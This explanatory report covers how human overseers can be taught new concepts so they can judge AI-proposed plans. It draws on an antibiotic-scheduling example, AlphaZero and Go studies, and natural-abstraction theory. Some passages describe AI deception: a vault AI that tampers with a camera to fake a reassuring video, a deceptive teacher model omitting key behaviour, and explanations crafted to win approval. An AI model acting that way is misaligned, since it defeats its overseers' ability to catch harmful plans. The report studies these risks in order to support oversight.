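# Teaching people new concepts so that they can judge an AI's plans

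## What does it mean to teach an overseer?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it is about to cause harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that is effective when it makes harms fewer and less severe. According to the paper, people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. Overseers who are given responsibility but lack these means provide only an illusion of control.

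Often, an AI system proposes a plan and a person, the *overseer*, must approve, reject or amend it before it is carried out. This becomes difficult when the system proposes a *superhuman plan*, one that no human expert could evaluate without help in the time available. The plan's length is part of the difficulty, but the harder problem is that it may depend on ideas the overseer has never encountered.

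There are two ways to help an overseer understand such a plan. Someone, often the AI itself, can compress the plan into a summary that fits what she already knows, or someone can extend her knowledge by teaching her new *concepts*. A concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that lets its holder sort new cases or choose actions better than before. In the procedure called *teach-then-approve*, overseers first learn the concepts a plan depends on and only then decide whether to approve it.

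### How far a summary can go

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the gap between planner and overseer with a thought experiment. An AI runs the machinery that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners cannot follow its longer sequences of actions, so they judge each sequence by the video the AI predicts it will produce. Some sequences produce a reassuring video by tampering with the camera.

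The owners think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The AI may instead track what occupies each point in space. Each has its own *ontology*, the set of basic concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world. A summary in effect translates from the AI's ontology into the overseer's.

With an honest translation, the owners could ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and act on a "no" without learning a new concept. Christiano and colleagues think that answers to narrow questions like this may be enough even for very powerful systems. If they are right, and someone finds a way to guarantee the honesty, much of the case for teaching overseers disappears. But honesty is hard to guarantee. Wherever humans can label the cases correctly, a system that translates what it has worked out gives the same answers as one that reports what a human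 would conclude from the video. Training on those cases therefore need not favour the honest system, and the three authors found a weakness in every training strategy they examined.

The vault example also leaves out a difficulty, because everyone knows what to ask about a diamond. In most expert fields, the overseer has to know which question matters before an honest answer can help her.

### An antibiotic schedule

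Antibiotic prescribing shows this well, and AI systems already produce plans for it, at least in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, Lee and Liu (2026) trained a program by trial and error to choose among three hypothetical drugs for 200 simulated patients over 30 days. Compared with random prescribing, the program cut the average share of resistant bacteria per patient from 62.6% to 48.2% and raised the cure rate from 32.9% to 48.2%. A hospital board would like these results, but a summary could report them accurately and still omit two facts. The program chose the broad-spectrum drug in 57% of cases, against about a third under random choice, although good practice usually means holding such drugs back. Patients also counted as cured if their bacterial count dropped below a threshold once, even if it rose again later.

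In a more ambitious hypothetical case, an AI proposes a treatment schedule for a whole network of hospitals. Doctors at every site would treat a certain group of infections with ciprofloxacin, then switch to gentamicin wherever resistance to ciprofloxacin appears. The reviewer is a senior physician who knows both drugs well but has never come across the idea the schedule depends on. This idea is *collateral sensitivity*, which means that bacteria that become resistant to one drug sometimes become more vulnerable to another. In *cross-resistance*, by contrast, resistance to one drug brings resistance to another.

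The summary she receives describes two approved drugs from different classes, given in a fixed order, and reports simulations that predict fewer resistant infections. She can check doses, costs, supplies and gentamicin's risk to the kidneys. She may even be reassured that the drugs are from different classes, thinking that resistance to one class is little evidence of resistance to another. Nothing in the summary suggests that the first drug could make the second less effective.

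If someone teaches the overseer the concept properly, she learns a sentence with blanks in it: resistance to drug A, acquired through mutation M in species S, raises or lowers vulnerability to drug B. Each blank gives her a question to ask about the plan, such as which mutation causes the resistance.

The species of bacteria matters most here. Chauhan, Enkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary trajectories determine feasibility of collateral sensitivity-based antibiotic treatment strategies*, tested this pair of drugs in this order. They grew bacteria in rising doses of ciprofloxacin and then measured how well gentamicin worked. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, eight of nine lineages became more vulnerable to gentamicin. In *Acinetobacter baumannii*, none did, and six of nine became more resistant to it. *Klebsiella pneumoniae* showed no change. The schedule might work well on wards where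 *Pseudomonas* is the main problem, but on wards where *Acinetobacter* is, it could produce resistance to both drugs. A physician who has been taught the concept can ask which species grow on each ward before she approves the schedule, while one who hasn't would learn of the problem from the infection figures, after both drugs had begun to fail.

Vulnerability to gentamicin also depends on which resistance mutations the bacteria carry. Chauhan and colleagues built 64 strains of *Escherichia coli* carrying every combination of six resistance mutations that are common in patients, and none was more vulnerable to gentamicin. When they let *E. coli* evolve resistance in the laboratory instead, 43 of 150 isolates were more vulnerable, mostly because of other mutations. Those mutations slowed growth, and the team did not find them enriched among resistant bacteria from patients. However, a review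 by Kashif, James and colleagues (2026), *Utilizing collateral effects of antibiotic resistance to sustain antibiotic efficacy*, cites an earlier experiment in which eight of ten *E. coli* strains became more vulnerable.

A careful reviewer would also ask how often anyone had repeated the experiment that the schedule relies on. In *Antibiotic collateral sensitivity is contingent on the repeatability of evolution*, Nichol, Rutter and colleagues (2019) modelled 225 ordered pairs of drugs and found 88 in which the first drug could make bacteria either more sensitive or more resistant to the second, depending on which mutations happened to arise. Someone who ran the simulated experiment once and picked a pair that looked collaterally sensitive would face a 51% chance of cross-resistance when using it. The timing of the switch also matters. In *Dynamic collateral sensitivity profiles highlight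 opportunities and challenges for optimizing antibiotic treatments*, Maltas, Huynh and Wood (2025) found that collateral resistance dominates early in adaptation in *Enterococcus faecalis*, so switching drugs early could be a mistake.

These laboratory results may not hold in hospitals. In *Identification of antibiotic pairs that evade concurrent resistance*, Beckley and Wright (2021) searched 448,563 test results from 23 hospitals for pairs of drugs where resistance to one went with susceptibility to the other. They found 6 among 875 pairs. In more than half the pairs, resistance to one drug went with resistance to the other, and *Pseudomonas*, the most promising species in the laboratory, had the largest share of such pairs. These findings don't refute the laboratory result, because hospital bacteria also pick up resistance genes from one another and have unknown treatment histories. A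 correlation across thousands of patients also doesn't measure a drug's effect on one infection. But the findings should make the physician ask for a trial before a rollout. So should the trials of rotating antibiotics in intensive care that Kashif and colleagues review, which found no significant overall change in deaths, though some units saw less new resistance. Chowdhury and Findlay (2025), in *Sequential antibiotic exposure restores antibiotic susceptibility*, found that collateral sensitivity did not hinder the rise of multidrug resistance across more than 450 evolution experiments.

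She would probably amend the plan. She might limit the schedule to a few wards where *Pseudomonas* dominates, require the laboratory to test isolates before each switch, and set a date to review the results.

The example is easier than the real problem in one respect, because microbiologists already understand collateral sensitivity and anyone can check the lesson against published experiments. For a superhuman plan, there may be no such experiments, and the overseer would have to get her evidence some other way.

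### Told, persuaded, able to predict, able to judge

People often confuse four different results of explaining a plan to someone. The physician has been *told* about collateral sensitivity once she can repeat that gentamicin works better after bacteria become resistant to ciprofloxacin. That claim covers only two drugs, and it is false for *Acinetobacter*.

The overseer is *persuaded* if the explanation makes her more willing to approve the plan. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, warns about text that looks like an explanation but serves only to get approval. He cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If a committee says it feels much clearer about the schedule, that is no evidence that it could spot a bad one.

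*Predicting* is harder to fake, provided that the questions are new. Teachers usually keep some cases out of the lesson, called *held-out cases*, to test whether the learner can apply the concept. *Systematic mapping of antibiotic cross-resistance and collateral sensitivity with chemical genetics* (Sakenova, Cacace and colleagues, 2024) provides a good set. The researchers evolved twelve lineages of *E. coli* to resist tetracycline and then tested them against azithromycin. Six lineages had become more vulnerable to azithromycin, four had become more resistant, and two had not changed. The more resistant lineages had lost a brake on the pumps that expel both drugs. The more vulnerable ones had altered their outer membrane, which let in less tetracycline and more azithromycin. A physician who had learned only that azithromycin works better on tetracycline-resistant bacteria would get six of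 the twelve right, while one who understood the concept could predict from a description of the mutation which way the effect should go.

To judge a plan, though, an overseer has to predict the plan's effects as well as the AI's behavior. Lumbroso proposes to score the record of an AI's decision by whether a second reader can predict from it what the AI will do when conditions change. This is a sensible test of a record, and it exposes explanations too vague to support a prediction. But the physician might predict perfectly that the AI will move every ward to gentamicin once resistance passes some level, and still have no idea how the bacteria there will respond to the drug.

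To *judge* a plan of this kind on its merits, she must be able to predict its results, but she must also decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on and whether the predicted result is acceptable. Lee and Liu describe the central trade-off in prescribing as one between benefit to the current patient and harm spread across everyone treated later. Two physicians could agree on every forecast and still vote differently because they weigh this trade-off differently.

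### What teaching must achieve

The physician can judge the schedule without being able to invent it. The AI had to search through drugs, orders and switching rules to find the schedule, but she can reject it in its present form by identifying one ward where it would do harm. Teaching therefore doesn't have to make the overseer a full expert, but it must enable her to find what would make the plan bad.

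*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) lists the questions that mathematical training makes habitual, including which assumptions a conclusion depends on and what would count as a counterexample. Asking these questions about the schedule leads directly to the species on the wards. Lumbroso would put part of the burden on the proposer, who would have to state, for every consequential choice, the condition under which it would have gone the other way. An honest entry for the choice of gentamicin might read "unless *Acinetobacter* is common here". The physician could check that against ward records in an afternoon, but she would need the concept to notice if the entry were missing.

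According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on whether errors are detectable at all, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Teaching improves only the overseer's ability to identify errors. If the hospitals do not record which species they find, even the best-taught physician in the network cannot answer the question she has learned to ask. If she may only accept or refuse the whole schedule, she cannot make the amendment she sees is needed.

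What a lesson covers matters as much as how clearly it is taught. A course could explain collateral sensitivity clearly, and be true in every statement, but never mention cross-resistance. The physician would come out more confident, and arguably worse placed than a colleague who knows that he doesn't understand the subject. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) makes the general point that an explanation can satisfy its recipient and still be false, and that a useful simplification has to preserve the relationships that matter for its intended use. A simplification used to approve this schedule has to include the fact that the effect can reverse. A lesson meant to help an overseer judge a plan should therefore start with the ways the plan could fail. A proposer will naturally want to teach the reasons the plan is supposed to work, but those are a poor guide to what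 the overseer needs.

### Two reasons for wanting understanding

So far, this report has treated understanding as a means of catching errors. Many people also want understanding for its own sake, and the two goals have different requirements.

Zhu and colleagues argue that human understanding would still matter even if an AI could both produce and check its results more reliably than any person, because people would still need to work out what they want, deliberate over shared priorities and satisfy their curiosity. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model act as a teacher, tracking what its user knows and leading them step by step towards concepts that may be superhuman. They value the growth in understanding itself, as a way for people to keep up with machines. Park, who writes "A proof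 is a product. Understanding is a capacity," wants people to be able to appreciate what machines discover and also to refuse it.

An overseer who learns a concept to verify a plan has a deadline, while someone who learns it for its own sake can take years, follow whatever interests them and settle for a partial understanding. The overseer's understanding can be narrow, since the physician does not need to know how bacterial pumps evolved, but it has to be correct wherever the plan might fail. Another kind of check can sometimes replace it. If a machine-checked proof establishes that a result is correct, people can rely on the result without understanding the argument, though they may still want to understand it.

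The curious learner and the physician also differ in how much they can trust the teacher. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their conversational method may suit high-stakes safety work poorly, because a deceptive model could leave out the behaviour that matters most. The curious learner can accept that risk and correct any misunderstanding later. The physician has to assume that the lesson may omit the weakest part of the schedule, and look for evidence that did not come from the system that wrote the schedule.

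## Have people learned concepts that a machine found first?

The physician could learn about collateral sensitivity because microbiologists had already worked it out. But a superhuman plan may depend on a concept that no person knows, and someone would have to find that concept inside the machine before anyone could teach it. *Concept transfer* means teaching people a concept that a machine learned first.

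The most direct attempt comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted what they took to be new concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Chess suits this kind of experiment because people have recorded their knowledge of it for centuries, which lets researchers compare the machine's ideas with human ones, and because ratings measure players' strength fairly precisely.

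### Getting a concept out of AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, with a search that plays those moves forward. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a list of weights, one per activation, and the weighted sum of the activations should be higher when the concept applies to the position. Researchers have found many familiar concepts in networks this way, but the method would miss any concept that a network doesn't store as a single direction.

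For a concept people already have, a researcher can collect positions that show it and look for weights that pick them out. For a concept nobody has, there are no labelled positions, so the team used AlphaZero's preferences instead. From each starting position, they took the line of play that the search favoured and some worse lines that it had also examined. They then looked for weights that gave the favoured line the higher score at every step:

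$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t \le T$$

Here $v$ is the list of weights, $z_t^{+}$ holds the activations $t$ steps into the favoured line, and $z_t^{-}$ holds those for a worse line. A list of zeros would meet these conditions as written, so a working version must require some gap between the two scores. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small drives most weights to zero, which gives a *sparse* direction that depends on few activations. The problem is convex, so an optimiser can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the team reversed the inequality.

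To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers chose positions where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points of Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. A direction found this way might still represent an idea AlphaZero had learned earlier, or fit only one position, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each candidate, the team gathered positions, called prototypes, that fitted the weights. The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of these positions. The team trained it on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on prototypes improved much more. Fifty passes through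 a small set of prototypes brought them to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, but the paper links that figure to the choice of student, so it isn't clear how many candidates failed because no student could learn them.

The second filter tested for novelty. The team fed positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations covered. In one late layer, the activations covered 7,857 directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. A concept passed if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games, no matter how many were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates after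 both filters. "Novel" here means poorly represented in recorded human play, so a grandmaster might already know a "novel" idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The trial had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations, but with no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

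| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's final score differs between versions of the study. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint by Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), gives it as 44%, or 7 of 16. The published version gives 7 of 15 but still lists a gain of six percentage points, which fits only the preprint's count. The pooled result is nearly the same with either count.

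Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the lesson, a net gain of eleven puzzles in total. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. Given these results, the standard error cannot be below about 0.32. At 0.32 the improvement would still be hard to attribute to luck, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be at 0.12.

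On one of the concepts that players did learn, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In an early puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead, let Black chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3 anyway. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas White would be lost if the pawn had not moved. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, but say this may not capture it fully. Strong players know all of these ideas, but the combination was new to the grandmaster, who called it useful though "not natural".

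Five concepts brought no improvement. Schut and colleagues suggest that uneven puzzle difficulty, differences in how teachable the concepts were, and overthinking may have affected scores. With only four puzzles before the lesson and four after, one hard puzzle could turn an unchanged score into a lower one. The players' individual answers are private, so nobody outside the team can tell which explanation is right. It is also hard to put into words what a player failed to learn. In another example from the study, most players would continue an attack on the enemy king, while AlphaZero drew its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The team's best label for this concept was, roughly, "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

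### What the chess trial leaves open

Four people are too few to support a general conclusion, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. World champions are scarce, so a larger sample would be hard to find, but the team could have added a control condition for the grandmasters. They used one for the student networks, because a weaker player might improve after studying any good chess. If the grandmasters had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved just as much, the explanation would be practice at this kind of puzzle or exposure to AlphaZero's general style.

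Schut and colleagues also raise the possibility that the lesson primed players to look for strange moves. They think elite players are less prone to this because they look for non-obvious ideas all the time. That may be true, but a world champion who has just scored 0 out of 12 has an obvious reason to try something different.

The first and last phases also used different puzzles. The team assigned them at random, but one set of twelve could still have been harder than the other. The player who started at zero gained the most, and the player who started highest gained the least. Luck in the first phase would tend to produce that pattern even if nobody had learned anything.

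For oversight, the choice of concepts matters more than the size of the sample. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. An overseer needs whichever concept the plan depends on, and such a test could easily reject it. The trial also counted agreement with AlphaZero as success. That makes sense in chess, where AlphaZero demonstrably wins, but an overseer has to be able to disagree with the machine when it is wrong, and the trial did not test for that.

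### A strategy passed down through generations

A larger experiment, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), did have a control group. In it, 1,155 people played online puzzles. Each puzzle was a network of points joined by links worth between −50 and +400 points, and players had ten moves to collect as many points as possible. They saw only the links leading out of points they had already visited. Players who always took the best visible link could earn at most 2,000 points, while those who accepted three losses of 50 early on reached links worth 400 and could earn up to 2,650. Because people tend to avoid losses, the team expected players to miss this strategy.

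The participants formed 30 chains of five generations, with eight players in each generation. In half of the chains, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs. The programs had trained on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while the people in that generation had time for six networks. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, repeated them and then tried to solve the same network alone. Finally, they solved four new networks as demonstrations for the next generation. Players knew that some demonstrators might be machines, but not which ones.

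Of the 600 people in the all-human chains, one discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it. Nine of the 15 chains that began with machines kept the strategy in every generation. In the other six, it spread to people and then died out. Across the later generations, players in the machine chains scored about 309 points more on average than those in the all-human chains. By the last generation, the advantage had shrunk to about 229 points.

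This experiment also gives better evidence than the chess trial of what people understood. No participant saw the same network twice, so the demonstrations tested whether players could apply the strategy to new cases. The team also asked players to write down how they approached the task, and players knew that the next generation would not see these notes. In the machine chains, between 30% and 50% of each generation wrote about accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody did in the all-human chains, except in the one where a player had found the strategy. The notes are good evidence that the players who described the strategy understood it. But at least half of the players in the machine chains never described it, and some of them may have been following a pattern they could not explain.

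However, the strategy fits in a single sentence, and Brinkmann and colleagues had looked for one that people could learn. In their pilot experiments, simple strategies were unsuitable because people found them without help, and strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard to learn and pass on. The successful strategy therefore came from a fairly narrow range between the two, much as the chess concepts came from the few that survived filtering.

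The participants also had reliable scores to guide them, and about 87% chose the highest-scoring demonstrator. In the team's computer simulations, good strategies failed to spread when rewards were noisy or when agents were poor at telling good performers from bad ones. Hospital infection figures are noisy, and a physician who must decide on a schedule before it begins has no results from it.

### Professional Go since AlphaGo

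The evidence from the board game Go covers thousands of experts over many years. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its most famous move was Move 37 of the second game. Go teachers recommend that kind of move only on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move.

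David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, says that the move is now part of Go knowledge. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), he also says that AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught successor to AlphaGo, rediscovered the corner patterns that people had developed over many centuries. It later replaced some of them with its own patterns, which professionals then studied and played.

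Silver is hardly a neutral witness, but game records support the claim that professionals changed how they play. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all. For each position, they used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to find the best move, then compared the chance of winning after that move with the chance after the human's. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) also found an improvement when they studied 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals.

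*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites a natural experiment in Go that gives stronger evidence than timing alone that the programs caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their peers who had access did.

#### Did the players memorise the moves?

Professional Go players might have improved by copying AI's moves. *Hybrid social learning* reports that agreement between human moves and an algorithm's choices has risen steeply since 2017, and suggests that people copy the machine's solutions and keep them. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who practise daily by reproducing a program's suggestions, and reports that the top-ranked player matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. That figure by itself is little evidence of copying,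 because about 40% of the moves that Shin and colleagues examined, going back to 1950, matched KataGo's choice.

Shin and colleagues tested whether copying explained the improvement. When they removed every move that matched KataGo's, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. They also looked at moves 21 to 50, which come too late in the game for anyone to have memorised the positions. By move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any sequence in the records, yet these later moves improved as well. Replies played just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line also improved.

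Another result in their data suggests that players learned something general. Before the programs appeared, a move that took a game outside the recorded sequences was, on average, about 0.6 percentage points worse for the player's chance of winning than other moves. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.1 points. Players also left the recorded sequences earlier. This held even when the team added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the historical records, so that copying one of those moves would no longer count as playing a new one.

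Rote copying therefore cannot explain the whole improvement. But these tests do not show that players know why their new moves work. A professional might learn a rule of thumb from a program, apply it successfully in unfamiliar positions and still be unable to say when it fails. The records contain players' moves but not their reasons, so researchers cannot use them to tell such a player from one who understands why the moves work.

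#### New moves, fewer patterns

The openings of these games look much more like copying. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the first eight alternating moves in a corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most common pattern after 2017 had almost never occurred before then, but soon made up 18.7% of play. The four most common patterns together rose from 8–13% of play to as much as 37%.

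This and the finding that moves became more novel can both be true, because Shin and colleagues compared sequences on the whole board, while Choi and colleagues looked at a single corner. Players can all use the same few corner patterns and still reach new positions sooner by combining them in different ways.

The convergence was greatest among the strongest players. In 2021, ten opening patterns made up 66.8% of play by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that the programs show which move is better without explaining why, so only a very good player can work out the reason and continue correctly. That is plausible, but the strongest players may instead prepare more thoroughly and copy more. Choi and colleagues also found that professionals now spend less time on these patterns and more on later stages that they cannot prepare, which is consistent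 with both explanations.

This kind of convergence would be a concern on a review panel, because reviewers who had all learned from the same program might overlook the same faults in its plans.

#### More complicated games

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change in style beyond the opening. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as nodes in a network. To measure how strongly two nodes depended on each other, they placed an extra stone at random many times and used KataGo to estimate whether control of both areas shifted together. They measured *tension* as the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. Tension is high when many parts of the board depend on each other, so that one move can affect several fights at once.

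Professional Go games became more tense between 1980 and 2026, and after 2016 their tension came close to that of Leela Zero, a strong neural-network program. The increase does not seem to come from copying the programs' simple habits. In tournaments between programs, they played far from the previous move and avoided contact with enemy stones, whereas professionals after 2016 played slightly closer to the previous move and made slightly more contact.

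AlphaGo cannot be the whole explanation, though, because tension began to climb after 2008, years before AlphaGo. It had been fairly steady until 2007. After the climb, it peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues note that the first rise coincided with earlier Go programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were not yet superhuman, so part of the trend may have come from something other than superhuman ideas.

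Their comparison of errors is the most relevant result for oversight. In balanced positions, human error rates rose steadily through the late middle of the game as fights accumulated, while the programs' error rates stayed low. Professionals seem to have learned to play more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as the machines do. An overseer could likewise become comfortable with a machine's style of planning well before she could spot its mistakes.

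Even after years of daily study, professional go players remain far weaker than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. The professionals clearly learned from the programs, but they have not learned most of what makes the programs strong.

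### Cases outside games

Outside games, there is seldom a program that can grade every human decision, and fewer experiments exist. One of them used photographs of the retina, from which neural networks can tell a patient's sex but eye doctors could not. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) visualised what such a network relied on and drew up 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. Five of these held up on new sets of images. Male eyes, for example, had more branches in their blood vessels and a darker area around the optic nerve. The team then taught the features to 26 eye doctors, who did no better than chance before the training and significantly better after it.

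This case is closer to what an overseer needs than the chess trial is. The researchers turned the network's pattern into statements that people could check, and tested them on new images before teaching them, so the ophthalmologists did not have to trust the network. But the features were visible and easy to describe, and people could check each answer against the patient's recorded sex. A concept behind a superhuman plan may have neither advantage.

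Machines can also produce short practical tips. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) asked participants to manage a virtual kitchen. An algorithm compared people's decisions with those of an optimal strategy and chose the simple rule that would do most to close the gap. In randomised experiments, people who received the algorithm's tip performed better than those who received tips from more intuitive sources. Participants combined the algorithm's tip with their own experience and found further improvements that it did not include.

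These experiments show that a machine can improve people's decisions with very little teaching. But people who are given a tip learn what to do without learning when it will stop working, which is what the physician most needed to know about the switch to gentamicin.

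## Can a human mind hold the concepts an AI uses?

The grandmasters and Go professionals learned from programs that played games people had invented. An AI that plans for hospitals or power grids may use concepts that no person has ever used, and people may be unable to learn them. Some researchers expect any capable mind to end up with much the same concepts, because every mind studies the same world. If so, teachers would mainly have to find the right words. Others expect that training a neural network can produce knowledge that people could acquire only with far more effort, or only in a form that leaves out what they care about.

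### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The hopeful view comes mainly from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different learners of the same world arrive at largely the same high-level concepts.

Wentworth argues from physics that noise wipes out most details of a system before they can affect anything far away. A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the angle the gear has turned. Similarly, billions of facts could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a slope, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent speed. A mind with limited memory would therefore do well to keep track of those few things and forget the rest.

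The hypothesis combines three claims, each of which could be wrong on its own. The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that matters far away from it. The second is that people's ordinary concepts are summaries of this kind. The third is that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same summaries.

Even if all this is broadly right, people may not have all the natural concepts yet. Some ancient cultures had no number zero, which seems as natural a concept as any. An AI might find many more such gaps. But zero is easy to learn once someone has thought of it, and teach-then-approve would look promising if all of an AI's unfamiliar concepts were like zero.

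People may also have concepts that an AI would not form. The concept of justice, for example, probably depends partly on human evolution and history, whereas the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees. Rival schools within one science often describe the same phenomenon in different terms, which suggests that there may be several useful sets of concepts rather than a single natural one. Wentworth has estimated the chance that his natural abstraction hypothesis basically fails at perhaps 10–20%.

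### Natural latents and a biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into mathematics. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes without observing the variable directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Split the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda] \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

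The condition on the left is *mediation*: once you know the latent, learning one part gives you no more information about the other. The condition on the right is *redundancy*: you could work out the latent from either part alone. $H$ is entropy, the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Real cases meet both conditions only approximately, and the theorems allow for that.

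Suppose you flip a bent coin in two batches of 1,000 without knowing its bias (the chance that it lands heads). Many heads in the first batch would make you expect many in the second. But once you learn that the bias is 0.7, the first batch no longer helps you predict the second, so the bias mediates between the batches. You could also estimate the bias from either batch, since each would contain about 700 heads, give or take 15. Neither estimate would be exact, but the two would nearly agree.

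Other variables meet only one of the conditions. A complete list of the first batch's flips mediates trivially, because it already contains everything in that batch, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch. You can usually tell from either batch whether heads outnumbered tails, but knowing this leaves the batches correlated, because a coin that favours heads may favour them slightly or heavily.

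The size of the parts matters too. Informal accounts of natural latents often require only that the latent can still be recovered when any one part is missing. With two parts, this means recovering it from either one alone. When each of 1,000 die rolls is its own part, the requirement is much weaker, because any 999 rolls reveal the die's bias fairly well but a single roll reveals almost nothing. Wentworth and Lorell get a better guarantee by treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

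Their central theorem is that any variable you can recover from each part is a function of any variable that mediates between the parts. If both batches carry the same information, it must have come through whatever connects them. In the coin example, the question is how well the bias determines whether heads or tails won the first batch. If every bias is equally likely to begin with, someone who has seen only the second batch still has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, on average. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows only the bias has, on average, at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits.

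### What the theorem says about translation

Imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latents. Both agree on where one part ends and the other begins, and each one's latents account for the whole connection between the parts. Under these conditions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be, if and only if hers is natural. In the approximate case,

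$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ how far Alice's falls short of redundancy. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

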